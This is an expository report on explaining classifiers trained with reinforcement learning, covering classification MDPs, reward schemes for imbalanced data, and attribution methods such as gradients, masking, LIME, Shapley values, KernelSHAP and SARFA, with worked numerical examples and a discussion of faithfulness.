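# Explaining classifiers trained with reinforcement learning after the fact: local and global explanations and how faithful they are

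## Classifiers trained with reinforcement learning and the explanations sought of them

A classifier is a program that gives each input one label from a fixed list. For example, it may label brain scans as normal or showing a tumour, or network connections as harmless or attacks. Most modern classifiers are neural networks trained by supervised learning, which adjusts the network to make the correct label for each training input more probable. In reinforcement learning (RL), the network instead chooses a label and receives a numerical reward, and training makes well-rewarded choices more likely. An RL classifier is a model trained this way, with class labels as its actions.

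Both kinds of training produce a network whose parameters people cannot interpret as reasons for its output. Those who have to act on that output, such as radiologists or security analysts, therefore want an explanation. They usually get a post-hoc one, which software computes from the trained model without changing it. The most common form is feature attribution, which assigns each input feature a number for its share in the output. It is hard to establish for any classifier whether those numbers match what drives the network. RL adds further complications, starting with what the network's outputs mean.

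### Classification as a Markov decision process

RL algorithms need a task stated as a Markov decision process (MDP), which has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule that leads from one state to the next, and a reward for each action in each state. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much less a reward counts for each step of delay. In *Optimal Interpretability-Performance Trade-off of Classification Trees with Black-Box Reinforcement Learning*, Kohler, Akrour and Preux (2023) write any labelled dataset as an MDP, which they call a classification MDP. Each state is a record from the dataset, and each action is a label. The reward is +1 if the label is right and -1 if it is wrong. The environment then draws the next record uniformly at random from the N records, whatever label the model chose.

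A policy maps an input to an action, or to probabilities over actions, so in a classification MDP a policy is a classifier. Kohler and colleagues state that the policy with the highest expected return also has the highest accuracy. This is because a policy that labels a share $A$ of the records correctly has an average reward per record of $A - (1 - A) = 2A - 1$. Its actions don't affect which record comes next, so the expected reward is the same at every step, and the expected discounted total is $(2A - 1)/(1 - \gamma)$. This total depends only on the policy's accuracy and rises with it.

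The same reasoning gives the Q-values, the model's estimates of the total reward that follows from taking a given action on a given input. In a classification MDP, the true Q-value of a label is its immediate reward plus a constant that all labels share. With γ = 0.99 and a flawless classifier, the right label has a Q-value of 100 and the wrong one 98. The 98 does not indicate strong support for the wrong label, because 99 points of each total come from later records and only the difference of 2 concerns the current one.

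Ending each episode after a single record removes that constant and loses nothing. The Q-value of a label is then $2p - 1$, where $p$ is the probability that the label is right, and the discount factor drops out. *Rectifying Regression in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines classification in this one-step form, where each label has an expected reward given the input and the classifier is a policy that should maximize this reward. The label doesn't affect any later step, so later consequences can't explain why the classifier chose it, as they usually do for a chess move.

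Many published systems nonetheless string unrelated records together into long episodes. McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 66 papers on deep RL in cybersecurity and found an incorrectly modelled MDP in 17 of them and minor modelling errors in 6 more. The errors they list include transitions that do not depend on the current state and action, as in a classification MDP. Such transitions trivially satisfy the Markov property, so the better objection is that multi-step methods are unnecessary here and that designers then invent dependencies between steps to make use of them. *Dueling Deep Q-Learning for Intrusion Detection* (2026) adds a bonus of up to 2 points to the reward for a correct label, which grows with the number of correct labels in a row. The reward for labelling a connection correctly therefore depends partly on how well the model labelled earlier, unrelated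 connections.

### What the trained network outputs

A deep Q-network (DQN) outputs one Q-value per label, and the classifier picks the label with the largest Q-value. Q-values can be negative and need not add up to one. A policy-gradient method such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) trains a network that outputs a probability for each label. During training, the method samples a label from these probabilities and adjusts them according to the reward. PPO also trains a critic, which estimates the total reward expected from a state, but the trained classifier does not use the critic to choose a label.

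An explanation of a 0.9 output therefore explains a different quantity for a DQN than for PPO. In a one-step task with a reward of +1 for a right label and −1 for a wrong one, a 0.9 output from a well-trained DQN implies a 95% chance that the label is right. With PPO, 0.9 is the probability that the policy picks the label, which need not track the chance that the label is right. If one label is right 60% of the time on a certain kind of input, the policy with the highest expected reward picks it with probability 1. Supervised training with cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers, would instead push the output towards 0.6.

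### Why train a classifier by reward

Sometimes a classifier has to be trained with reinforcement learning (RL) because there are no labels. *Machine Learning* (2025), a lecture note, describes this case, where the trainer has only a black box that returns a score for whichever output the classifier tried. In most of the literature on RL classifiers, labels do exist, and the training code computes the reward from them. RL is usually chosen there because some errors matter more than others, typically because one class is rare.

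*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Imbalanced Classification* (Lin, Chen and Qi, 2019) set the pattern that many later systems follow. Its DQN receives +1 for classifying a record of the rare class correctly and -1 for getting it wrong, but only +λ or -λ for a record of the common class, with λ between 0 and 1. The best results came when λ equalled the ratio of rare to common records. With 250 rare and 12,000 common film reviews, for example, λ is about 0.02, which gives the two classes roughly equal total influence on the network's training.

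Unequal rewards also change which answer is best. In the one-step case, if a record belongs to the rare class with probability $p$, answering "rare" earns $p - \lambda(1 - p)$ on average, and answering "common" earns the negative of that. "Rare" is therefore the better answer whenever $p > \lambda/(1 + \lambda)$, a threshold of just under 2% when $\lambda = 0.02$. A policy that maximises this reward no longer maximises accuracy, and it may raise an alarm over a record that is probably harmless. The reward function is part of the true reason for such an alarm, but a list of feature attributions does not include it.

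Lowering the decision threshold after training could lead a supervised classifier with good probabilities to make the same decisions. Lin and colleagues compared this remedy with the DQN and other methods, scoring each by G-mean, the geometric mean of the shares of each class that it labels correctly. On the film reviews with 2% rare cases, the DQN reached 0.682, a supervised loss with unequal costs 0.559, threshold adjustment 0.355, and an ordinary supervised network 0.034. The DQN came first in 22 of 23 imbalanced settings, and threshold adjustment came first in the other, an image task with 0.5% rare cases. On balanced data, the DQN and the ordinary network were within 0.006 of each other on all six datasets. Since ideal versions of these remedies would make much the same decisions, the DQN's lead has to come from how well it learned from few examples. Lin and colleagues point to the rule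 that an episode ends as soon as the model misses a rare case, which makes the stored training experience less imbalanced.

That rule also means their task is not quite one-step, because a correct answer on a rare record lets the episode continue and earn more rewards. Their discount factor of 0.1 keeps this effect small, since future rewards add at most about 0.11 to an immediate reward of 1. Maci, Urbano and Coscia (2024), in *Deep Q-Networks for Imbalanced Multi-Class Malware Classification*, extended the scheme to eight malware families, with smaller rewards for more common families. They kept a similar ending rule but set the discount factor to 0.8, so future rewards can total up to four times the largest single reward, which makes the model's Q-values much less informative about the file being classified.

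Rewards can be unequal for reasons other than rarity. Ferdous, Islam and Islam (2026), in *SA-DRL*, trained ransomware detectors on a balanced set of 1,000 malicious and 1,000 harmless programs, with a penalty of 2 for a missed attack and 0.5 for a false alarm. Their chosen model missed 0.8% of attacks, against 2.47% for the best supervised baseline. They chose it from 32 configurations, with a low miss rate as the first criterion, so the comparison somewhat overstates its advantage. The average across all configurations better isolates the effect of the reward, and unequal penalties cut the average miss rate by 43% relative to equal ones.

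The case for training with rewards is much weaker when all errors are equally serious. Zou, Singelée and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, trained the same image networks with reinforcement learning and with supervised learning. The networks trained with reinforcement learning were two to five percentage points less accurate on three datasets (88.5% against 90.7% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs). Their training also took 2,000 passes through the data, compared with 100 for supervised training.

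*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives one reason why training classifiers with reinforcement learning can be slow. If $p$ is the probability that the model labels an input correctly, training on expected reward follows the gradient $\nabla p$, while cross-entropy follows $\nabla \log p = \nabla p / p$. An input that the model labels correctly 1% of the time therefore gets a hundred times more weight under cross-entropy than under expected reward. On ImageNet, where an untrained network is right about once in a thousand tries, a standard policy-gradient method made no meaningful progress, while cross-entropy training improved steadily.

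By contrast, Stember and Shalu (2021), in *Deep reinforcement learning with automated label extraction from clinical reports*, trained a DQN on only 90 brain scans and reported 92% accuracy, against 66% for a supervised network. But 40 of their 61 test scans were normal, so a program that always answered "normal" would also have scored 66%. The comparison shows that their supervised network failed, but not that supervised training must fail on 90 scans.

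The experiments by Zou and colleagues are also relevant to explanation, although they studied attacks on classifiers and tested no explanations. They measured the gradient of the loss with respect to the input image, which measures how a small change in each pixel would change the loss. These gradients were smaller in the network trained with reinforcement learning than in its supervised counterpart, and their direction changed more when the image received a little random noise. Several attribution methods use input gradients, so their results may well be less stable on an RL classifier.

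### Three jobs for reinforcement learning, and which model to explain

Papers that announce "RL for classification" describe at least three different arrangements, and an explanation of one model tells little about another.

In the systems of Lin, Maci, Ferdous, Stember and their co-authors, reinforcement learning trains the classifier itself. The network that learned from reward also outputs the label, so it is the model to explain.

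In other systems, RL helps build a separate classifier. In *Image Classification with Deep Reinforcement Active Learning* (2024), an RL agent picks which images a person should label next, and its reward is the gain in accuracy of another network trained on them. Maci and colleagues cite malware detectors in which a DQN selects the features that a conventional classifier will use. The agent plays no part once the classifier is in use, so an explanation of a diagnosis or an alarm has to come from the classifier, and it can be explained like any classifier built without RL. It is also legitimate to ask why the agent dropped a feature, but that question is about how the classifier was built.

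In the remaining arrangement, RL trains the model to make a real sequence of decisions about what to measure next. *SDM-Q* (Mu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) does this to diagnose Alzheimer's disease and classify cancers from three kinds of molecular data (gene expression, DNA methylation and microRNA), each of which requires a laboratory test. The model starts with gene expression, and at each stage it either orders another test or stops and gives a diagnosis. Ordering a test brings no immediate reward. Stopping brings +1 for a correct diagnosis or -1 for a wrong one, minus the cost of all tests ordered.

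Here actions do have delayed consequences, because a test changes the information available to the model at the next stage. If the chance of a correct diagnosis is $p_1$ now and would be $p_2$ after a test of cost $c$, the test is worth doing when $2(p_2 - p_1) > c$, ignoring discounting. At a cost of 0.2, a further test has to raise the chance by more than ten percentage points, and at 0.6 by more than thirty. The trained models were consistent with this. On the breast cancer data, raising the cost of the third test from 0.2 to 0.6 reduced the average number of data types per patient from about 1.64 to 1.07.

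Mu and colleagues train the model with Q-learning, but its Q-values only rank "stop" against the available tests. The diagnosis comes from a separate output branch, which is trained on labels with cross-entropy and shares its internal representation with the Q-value branch. An attribution for the Q-value of "stop" therefore concerns why the model requested no more tests, and one for the classification branch concerns why it predicted a particular cancer subtype. The paper's table shows that the model stopped after one data type for more than 99% of breast cancer subjects, and its accuracy on that dataset was 86.1%. The 99% figure appears in the abstract as the share of subjects who "achieve accurate classification" from a single data type, which conflates stopping with classifying correctly.

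One network can also make both decisions. *Credit risk prediction model for listed companies based on improved reinforcement learning* uses a single agent whose actions include both "acquire feature *i*" and "predict default". The agent receives a penalty for each feature it acquires, and rewards are larger for the rare class of defaulting firms. It compares its value for "predict default" directly with its values for acquiring more features. A complete explanation of a prediction would have to cover why the agent chose that label over the other one and why it chose to predict instead of acquiring another feature.

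### Kinds of explanation, and what makes one faithful

One can train a model that people can read directly instead of explaining an opaque network afterwards. This is called intrinsic interpretability. Kohler and colleagues pursue it with the same classification MDP, adding actions that test whether a feature lies above or below a threshold, each with a small penalty. A policy that acts only on the test results is a decision tree, and anyone can follow its path to a label. Finding a good tree by RL proved difficult. They tested an earlier algorithm on five toy problems with 16 data points each, all solvable by a tree with two levels of tests, and no version of it consistently found the best tree. Results like this help explain why so many people keep the neural network and explain it post hoc. Larriva-Novo, Pérez Miguel and colleagues (2024) did so for an intrusion detector in *Post-Hoc Categorization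 Based on Explainable AI and Reinforcement Learning for Improved Intrusion Detection*. A common tool for this is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing an outcome among the players who produced it.

Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation concerns one decision on one input, such as why the detector flagged a particular file. A global explanation describes how the model behaves over all inputs, such as which features it relies on most. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) sorts more than 250 papers by what they explain and identifies one further target, a particular sequence of interactions between an agent and its environment. A one-step classifier has no such sequences, so much of that literature does not apply to it. It makes sense to explain the sequence for a system like SDM-Q, which runs several tests in turn.

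The most important property of an explanation in this report is faithfulness, the degree to which it matches what actually determines the model's output. Some authors call it fidelity. It is easy to confuse with plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation looks to a person. Suppose a ransomware detector has learned to rely on a quirk of the machine on which researchers recorded the malicious samples. Most analysts would accept an explanation that cites rapid file encryption, even though it would be false of the model. The correct explanation, which cites the quirk, would look like a bug in the explanation software. An analyst who sees only the explanation and the file cannot tell whether the explanation is faithful, because she knows how ransomware behaves but not what the network relies on.

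## How attribution methods score the inputs behind one decision

Attribution methods score how much each feature mattered to a decision by computing a quantity from the trained network. Different methods use different quantities, and their scores can differ widely for the same decision. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, trace the differences to choices built into each method, such as what replaces an absent feature and which altered inputs count as nearby. They conclude that every attribution method makes such assumptions. An attribution can therefore be computed correctly but not measure what the analyst intended.

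A detector with two yes/no features shows how the methods differ. Each feature is on half the time, independently of the other. The detector gives an "attack" probability of 0.9 if both are on and 0.1 otherwise. Suppose both are on and the detector raises an alarm. The features play identical roles, so every method below gives them equal scores, but the size of those scores depends on the method.

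### Gradients

The cheapest method computes the gradient of the output with respect to the input. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, introduced it for image classifiers by analogy with a linear model. If the score of class $c$ were $w^T x + b$, the size of each weight in $w$ would show how strongly its pixel affects the score. A deep network is not linear, but close to a particular image $x_0$ a linear function approximates it:

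$$S_c(x) \approx w^T x + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x}\right|_{x_0}$$

The saliency of a pixel is the absolute value of the derivative of the network's output with respect to that pixel. In a colour image, it is the largest such value among the pixel's colour channels. One backward pass through the network computes the saliency of every pixel. Because the vector of derivatives is a Jacobian, the RL literature often calls the result Jacobian saliency.

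In *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Schaul and colleagues (2015) applied gradient maps to game-playing agents. Their dueling network is a DQN with two streams. The value stream estimates how good the current state is, whatever the agent does, and the advantage stream estimates how much better or worse each action is than the others. In the racing game Enduro, the value stream was sensitive to the road, the horizon and the displayed score, while the advantage stream was sensitive to the image mainly when a car was directly ahead. In a classifier with this architecture, only the advantage stream affects which label is chosen, so a gradient map of the value stream does not explain the label.

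A gradient describes the effect of a very small change, which suits pixels better than yes/no features. Suppose one network computes $0.1 + 0.8\,x_1 x_2$ and another computes $0.1 + 0.8\,x_1^2 x_2^2$, where each feature is 1 when on and 0 when off. Both networks agree with the small detector on all four possible inputs, but when both features are on, the gradient for each feature is 0.8 in the first network and 1.6 in the second. No real record has a feature that is half on, so the training data cannot determine which gradient the network will have.

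Gradients can also be noisy. SmoothGrad, a common remedy, averages them over several copies of the input with random noise added. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies it to RL agents with 20 copies per input. It may also help with RL classifiers, since Zou and colleagues found that noise changed the direction of these classifiers' gradients more than it did in supervised networks. The average is steadier, but it describes the network's behaviour around the input and may differ from the gradient at the input.

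### Blurring and masking

Perturbation methods hide part of the input and measure how much the output changes. They need something to put in the place of what they hide, and the replacement can add information of its own. A grey square, for example, might make an image classifier more confident that it sees an elephant. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, therefore blur a small region instead. For a game frame $I$ and a location $(i,j)$, the altered frame is

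$$I' = I \odot (1 - M) + A \odot M$$

where $A$ is a blurred copy of the whole frame, $M$ is a mask that fades out with distance from $(i,j)$, and $\odot$ multiplies the images pixel by pixel. If the ball in a game of Pong is at that location, the blur makes its position less certain. The saliency of the location is

$$S(i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert \pi_u(I) - \pi_u(I') \rVert^2$$

where $\pi_u$ is the vector of logits. These are the raw scores, one per action, that the softmax function converts into probabilities by exponentiating each and dividing by the total.

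Scoring each location takes a separate pass through the network. Greydanus and colleagues scored only every fifth pixel in each direction, which reduces 6,400 passes to 256 for a frame of 80 by 80 pixels. Their score adds up squared changes over all actions, so it is never negative and cannot show whether a region counted for or against the chosen action.

Object saliency does show the direction. Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, locate the objects in a game frame by comparing it with stored pictures of them. They paint over one object at a time in the background colour and compute

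$$w = Q(s,a) - Q(s_o,a)$$

where $s_o$ is the frame without the object. A positive $w$ means that the object raised the Q-value of the action, and a negative one means that it lowered it. Iyer and colleagues put the cost at $2k$ passes for $k$ objects. In fact $k + 1$ would do, because the Q-value of the original frame is the same in every subtraction.

The same subtraction works on a table of features if one sets each feature in turn to a neutral value. In the small detector, switching off either feature lowers the output from 0.9 to 0.1, so each scores 0.8. The scores add up to 1.6, more than the whole output, because each feature gets full credit for an effect that needs both. If a detector instead raises an alarm when *either* feature is on, switching off one of two active features changes nothing, so both score zero even though they alone caused the alarm.

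Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) also argue in *Exploratory Not Explanatory* that blurring and masking create images the game would not generate, and that the network's response to those images may be poorly defined.

### LIME

Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations (LIME) alters many parts of the input at once and fits a simple model, called a surrogate, to imitate the complex model's responses. In *Explainability in Deep Reinforcement Learning, a Review into Current Methods and Applications*, Hickling, Zenati and colleagues (2022) name LIME and SHAP as the methods researchers most often use to assign importance values to inputs.

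Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe the procedure. The software divides the input $x$ into components that a person can recognise, such as words or patches of an image. It switches off a random selection of them, queries the classifier $f$ on the altered input $z$, and repeats this many times. Each sample gets a weight $\pi_x(z) = \exp(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2)$, where $D$ is the distance from the original input and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls off. The software then selects at most $K$ components and fits a linear model $g$ to them by minimising

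$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2$$

where $z'$ records which components were on. The coefficients of $g$ are the explanation. LIME needs no access to the inside of the classifier, and $f$ can be either the probability of a class or a 0/1 indicator of whether the classifier chose it. With 5,000 samples, explaining a prediction by 1,000 decision trees took under three seconds on a laptop. For a large image network it took about ten minutes.

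The choice of $\sigma$ changes the coefficients even for the small detector. If all four combinations of on and off have equal weight, the best linear fit gives each feature a coefficient of 0.4. If the weight halves with each feature switched off, the coefficient is 0.53, and it approaches 0.8 as the neighbourhood shrinks further. Each value is the correct slope of the best linear fit over its neighbourhood.

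The fit can also be poor. With equal weights, the linear model outputs 0.7 for the input it is meant to explain, where the detector outputs 0.9. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful linear explanation if the classifier is highly non-linear close to the input, and suggest reporting how well the linear model fits. The choice of components limits the explanation too. If a classifier labels every sepia photograph "retro", no list of image patches can express that rule. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) argues that users should not overlook the uncertainty that random sampling and other choices in the procedure add.

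### Shapley values

Shapley values address the problem of joint credit that makes the masking scores add up to 1.6. They come from cooperative game theory, where a characteristic function $v$ gives the payoff each possible group of players achieves. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) illustrates them with a 100-seat parliament. Parties A and B have 49 seats each, party C has 2, and a vote needs a simple majority to pass. Any two parties can pass a vote together but none can alone, so each has a Shapley value of one third, despite the difference in seats.

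To compute the value, imagine the players joining one after another in a random order. A player's marginal contribution is the change in payoff when it joins, and its Shapley value is the average of that change over all orders. For player $i$ in a set of players $F$, this is

$$\phi_i(v) = \sum_{C \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|C|!\,(|F| - |C| - 1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl(v(C \cup \{i\}) - v(C)\bigr)$$

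The fraction is the share of player orderings in which the players before $i$ are exactly those in $C$. To explain a classifier, the features are treated as the players, and $v(C)$ is the model's output when only the features in $C$ are known.

Shapley values are the only ones that satisfy four axioms:

- **Efficiency:** the values add up to the output with all features known minus the output with none known.
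- **Linearity:** if a model is a weighted sum of two others, each feature's value is the same weighted sum of its values in the two.
- **Symmetry:** two features that make equal contributions to every group get equal values.
- **Nullity:** a feature that contributes nothing to any group gets zero.

Nullity does not follow from efficiency, linearity and symmetry, although Beechey and colleagues write that it does. Dividing the total equally among all features satisfies those three axioms, yet it gives credit to features that don't affect the model's output. Nullity rules out this equal division, so it matters a great deal for faithfulness.

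For the small detector, we can treat a feature as unknown by averaging the output over its possible values. If neither feature is known, all four combinations are equally likely, and the average output is $0.25 \times 0.9 + 0.75 \times 0.1 = 0.3$. If one feature is known to be on, the other is on half the time, so the average is 0.5. If both are known to be on, the output is 0.9. A feature therefore contributes $0.5 - 0.3 = 0.2$ if it joins first and $0.9 - 0.5 = 0.4$ if it joins second. Averaging over the two orders gives each feature a contribution of 0.3. The two contributions add up to 0.6, the difference between the output with both features known (0.9) and the average output with neither known (0.3).

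The same calculation applies to the other inputs. When both features are off, each receives −0.1, which accounts for the drop from 0.3 to 0.1. When only one is on, it receives +0.1 and the other receives −0.3. The feature that is on therefore has a positive attribution for "attack" even though the output is only 0.1 and the detector raises no alarm. A positive attribution means that a feature raised the output relative to the average, but other features may have outweighed it.

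Averaging over an unknown feature without regard to the known ones is harmless here because the features are independent. Sarpong and Commey note that when features depend on each other, this average gives different Shapley values from an average conditioned on the known features. Ignoring the known features can also bring in off-manifold inputs, which are artificial records that could not occur in the real data.

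### KernelSHAP step by step

With $M$ features there are $2^M$ groups to evaluate, about a trillion for 40 features. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced KernelSHAP, which approximates the Shapley values by querying the model on a sample of the groups. It works on any model because it only needs the outputs.

The user chooses background data, which are records whose values stand in for unknown features. The SHAP library's documentation suggests using the whole training set for small problems, and a single reference record or a summary by clustering for larger ones. The scores depend on this choice. With all four combinations of feature values as background, each feature of the small detector scores 0.3. If the only background record has both features off, the output with nothing known is 0.1 and each feature scores 0.4. If the background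 consists of other alarms with both features on, swapping in their values changes nothing, and both features score zero.

The software samples groups of features. For each group, it keeps the values those features have in the record being explained and takes the values of all other features from the background data. By default, it samples $2M + 2048$ groups for $M$ features, or 2,128 groups for 40 features.

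For each group of inputs, the software runs the model with every background record and averages the outputs to estimate $v$. Explaining one decision with 2,128 groups and 100 background records takes 212,800 model outputs.

**Fit a weighted linear model.** The linear model has one coefficient per feature, and a group of size $|C|$ has the weight

$$\frac{M - 1}{\binom{M}{|C|}\,|C|\,(M - |C|)}$$

Kernel SHAP gives the most weight to very small and very large groups of features. The empty group and the group with all features would have infinite weight, so the linear model has to match the classifier's output on both exactly. Lundberg and Lee proved that with these weights the coefficients are the Shapley values. LIME fits the same kind of linear model, but its weights are chosen by judgement and generally don't produce Shapley values.

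In the small detector, the intercept has to be 0.3 and the two coefficients have to add up to 0.6. Only the two groups with a single feature remain to fit, each with an output of 0.5 and a weight of one half. The regression minimises

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.3 + \beta_1 - 0.5)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.3 + \beta_2 - 0.5)^2$$

subject to $\beta_1 + \beta_2 = 0.6$, and the solution is 0.3 for each. The fitted model then gives 0.6 for a group with one feature, where the true value is 0.5. It misses because the features work together, which a sum of separate contributions cannot express. The values 0.3 and 0.3 do not reveal that the alarm needs both features. A detector with an additive rule could receive exactly the same attributions.

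When the software samples only some of the groups, the results vary from run to run. Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, found in repeated runs that almost all of the error was random variation rather than systematic bias. They derived a variant whose variance is inversely proportional to the number of samples, so halving its typical error takes about four times as many. They also recommend querying the complement of each sampled group, in which every feature is switched the other way, because this reduced the variation for the same number of queries.

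The library's limit on how many features receive a score deserves as much attention as the sample size. Since version 0.47, KernelSHAP by default keeps scores for only ten features and sets the rest to zero. Those ten scores must still add up to the whole difference between the output and the baseline. With this default, an analyst who explains a detector with 40 features will see at least 30 zeros, even though many of those features may have affected the output.

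### Which output to explain

All of these methods explain a number, and a classifier produces several that could be used. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) notes that attribution methods often do not distinguish clearly between logits and probabilities. The table shows the Shapley values for the small detector when both features are on. The Q-value row assumes one-step training with rewards of +1 and −1, and that the detector's output is the true chance of an attack.

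| Output explained | Value for this input | Value with no feature known | Share of each feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "attack" | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Log-odds (difference between the two logits) | 2.20 | −1.10 | 1.65 |
| Q-value of "attack" | 0.8 | −0.4 | 0.6 |
| Label (1 for "attack", 0 otherwise) | 1 | 0.25 | 0.375 |

Only the scale changes here, because the detector has two possible outputs. In a more realistic model, the ranking can change too. Suppose the log-odds of an attack are $-4 + 2x_1 + 8x_2$, where $x_1$ is on in half of all records and $x_2$ in 90% of them. With both on, the Shapley values for the log-odds are 1.0 for $x_1$ and 0.8 for $x_2$. For the probability, the order reverses, with values of 0.01 and 0.09. The probability is already 0.98 with $x_2$ alone, so turning on $x_1$ can raise it only slightly. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley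 Values* (2021) reports a similar change of order between log-odds and probabilities, and *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (2021) finds that even the sign of a feature's Shapley value can differ.

For a policy trained with PPO, the label's probability is the natural output to explain, since it determines how often the policy picks that label. But with two labels, the gradient of the probability $p$ equals the gradient of the log-odds times $p(1-p)$, a factor of about 0.001 when $p$ is 0.999. Training on reward pushes probabilities towards 0 or 1, so a map of the probability's gradient can be nearly blank when the policy is confident. Greydanus and colleagues chose logits for their blur method because these gave sharper maps.

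Explaining a single logit also has a drawback, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves all probabilities unchanged, even when that amount depends on the input. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) shows that two models can therefore give the same probabilities near an input but have very different logit gradients. Explaining the difference between two logits avoids this problem because the shared amount cancels.

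With a DQN, it also helps to explain the difference $Q(\text{attack}) - Q(\text{harmless})$ instead of a single Q-value, because the difference is closer to the choice between the labels. In a classification MDP, the Q-values of all labels include the same constant, which stands for rewards on later records. A perfectly learned constant would not affect Shapley values, since it is present whichever features are known, but a trained network only estimates it, and the estimate may vary with the input. In systems such as that of Maci and colleagues, where the label affects whether the episode continues, later rewards are also a real part of the Q-value. By linearity, the attribution for the difference equals the difference between the attributions for the two Q-values.

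Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023) point out in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* that averaging discrete actions, such as a classifier's labels, is meaningless. If 1 stands for a worm, 2 for a trojan and 3 for spyware, averaging the labels for a worm and spyware gives 2, which wrongly implies a trojan. A 0/1 indicator of whether the classifier chose a given label, as in the table, solves this. Gradient methods still fail on the indicator, because a tiny change in the input almost never changes the label. Beechey and colleagues also separate explanations of what an agent does from explanations of the reward it predicts, and an attribution for a single Q-value explains predicted reward.

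### SARFA: features specific to the chosen action

Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Your Move*, developed Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution (SARFA) because earlier saliency maps highlighted features that had little to do with the chosen action. Their main example is a chess position in which the engine Stockfish moves a bishop to trap Black's rook and queen. White's queen has no part in the tactic, but the methods of Greydanus and Iyer both mark it as important because removing it weakens White's position so much that the values of all moves fall. The method of Greydanus and colleagues also wrongly marks a black pawn, because it responds to changes in the value of any action. Removing the pawn makes another bishop move more attractive but doesn't affect the value of the chosen one.

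SARFA handles the queen by comparing the chosen action $\hat a$ with the alternatives. It applies a softmax to the Q-values,

$$P(s,\hat a) = \frac{e^{Q(s,\hat a)}}{\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}}$$

and computes $\Delta p = P(s,\hat a) - P(s',\hat a)$, where $s'$ is the state without the feature. If removing the queen lowers all Q-values equally, $\Delta p$ is zero.

For the pawn, SARFA applies a softmax to the remaining actions only, before and after the removal, and measures how far the two distributions differ with the Kullback-Leibler divergence $D_{KL}$. This is zero when they are identical and grows as they diverge. The final score combines the two parts through their harmonic mean, which is low if either part is low:

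$$K = \frac{1}{1 + D_{KL}}, \qquad S = \frac{2K\,\Delta p}{K + \Delta p}$$

SARFA needs one query per feature plus one for the original input. It does not specify how to remove a feature, as *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (2021) notes, so users must still choose between blurring, masking and other replacements. The formula also assumes that $\Delta p$ is positive, so it gives no meaningful score to a feature that counted against the chosen action.

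On a classifier with two labels, half of the method has no effect. Setting aside the chosen label leaves only one, whose share is always 1, so $D_{KL}$ is zero and $K$ is 1. The score becomes $2\Delta p/(1 + \Delta p)$, which ranks features as $\Delta p$ does. The comparison with the other label can still be useful, but less often than in chess. In one-step training with rewards of +1 and −1, the true Q-values of the two labels are each other's negatives, so no feature can raise or lower both. A feature can move both Q-values in the same direction, as White's queen does in chess, only through estimation errors or through later rewards in long episodes.

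With more labels, the adjustment for other actions can lower the scores of features that matter to the analyst. Suppose a malware classifier has Q-values of 2, 0 and 0 for three families, and hiding a feature changes them to 0, 2 and 0. That feature decides between the first family and the second. SARFA gives it 0.71, but would give 0.81 to a feature whose removal lowered the first family's probability by the same amount and raised the other two equally. Lowering the score makes sense for the chess pawn, which had no effect on the chosen move's value. But in diagnosis or malware analysis, the analyst often wants to know what rules out the closest alternative.

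The scores also depend on the scale of the rewards. With Q-values of 0.8 and −0.8 for the small detector, switching off either feature gives a SARFA score of 0.80. Multiplying all rewards by ten would leave every decision of a well-trained classifier unchanged but would raise that score to almost exactly 1.

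## From one decision to the whole classifier

A team that has to approve a detector needs a global explanation, but each attribution described so far concerns only one input. The most common solution is to average attributions over many records. Other methods fit a readable model to the classifier's decisions, group its inputs into a graph of similar states, or select some decisions to show people. Researchers developed the last two methods for agents that act in sequences, so they are harder to apply to a classifier that labels unrelated records.

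### Averaging attributions

The small detector has four equally common inputs. The first feature's Shapley value is 0.3 when both features are on, 0.1 when only the first is on, −0.1 when both are off, and −0.3 when only the second is on.

The signed mean of these values is zero, as it would be for any model with independent features. By the efficiency property, the attributions for a record add up to its output minus the average output, and these differences cancel over all records. When the features are independent, each feature's attributions also cancel separately. A signed mean over all records therefore can't show which features matter.

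Practitioners usually report the mean absolute value $E|\phi_i(x)|$ instead, which is 0.2 for each feature here. This score ranks features, but it combines how often a feature matters with how much it matters. A feature that contributes 0.5 on 2% of records and nothing elsewhere scores 0.01, the same as one that contributes 0.01 to every record. This is a drawback for RL classifiers, many of which are built to find a rare class. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable AI for Trees*, plotted the attributions of every record instead of a single bar per feature. In a mortality model built on data from 14,407 people, these plots revealed risk factors with large effects on few people.

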